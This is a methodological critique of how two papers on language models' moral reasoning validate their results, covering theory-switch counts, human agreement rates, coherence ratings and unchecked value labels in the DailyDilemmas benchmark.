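The order of the theories matters because the paper counts a switch whenever the leading theory changes from one step to the next. It finds switches in 55% to 58% of pairs of consecutive steps. In half of the steps, the leading theory has 35 points or fewer, so a small change in the scores could often change the leader. A more useful check would measure how often people and the model put the same theory first.

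In a second task, people judged whether the move from one theory to the next was justified. They approved it in 85 of 90 judgments (94.4%). The five rejections could involve two to five different items, so the upper bound on the share of moves that at least one checker would reject is between 12.1% and 19.9%. Treating the 90 judgments as 90 items would give 11.3%, which is too low.

The 94.4% also does not measure agreement with the model. The model scored each switch from 0 to 1, and reasoning with no switches automatically scored 1. Such reasoning made up 16% to 18% of the total, but the average score was only 0.185 to 0.191, so the switches must have averaged between 0.01 and 0.03. Either the model rated nearly all of them unjustified or it gave its approvals almost no confidence. People approved nearly all of them, so the 94.4% seems to be evidence against the model's verdicts, although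 the paper presents it as support for the annotations.

The third task, which asked people to rate the coherence of reasoning from 0 to 100, shows how a check can fail for practical reasons. For 54 of the 90 ratings, the model doing the rating had scored text that either mixed two models' reasoning or came from a different model than the one people read. People also gave exactly 80 in 35 of the 90 ratings. The paper reports both problems and doesn't claim that this task validates its coherence measure.

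### No check of the labels

Chiu and colleagues designed their validation of DailyDilemmas without human annotators because some of the dilemmas could upset people. They compared 90 dilemmas with Reddit posts themselves and judged about half to be similar, but this comparison tested the stories, not the value labels.

The closest thing to a test of the benchmark's labels was a word search. It looked for the assigned values, or related words, in the top comments on five posts that closely matched the benchmark's dilemmas. About 60% of the values appeared. The other 40% aren't necessarily wrong, since people can discuss whether to lie to a friend without mentioning loyalty. Some of the 60% may be wrong, because a commenter could use "trust" in a different sense. Since no person checked any of the labels, the formal upper bound on the error rate is 100%.

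In the paper, GPT-4-turbo tended to choose actions labeled with truthfulness, by a margin of 9.4%, while Mixtral-8x7B tended to reject them, by 9.7%. This difference depends less on the accuracy of the labels than the finding that models prefer care to loyalty does, because it compares two models on the same labels.
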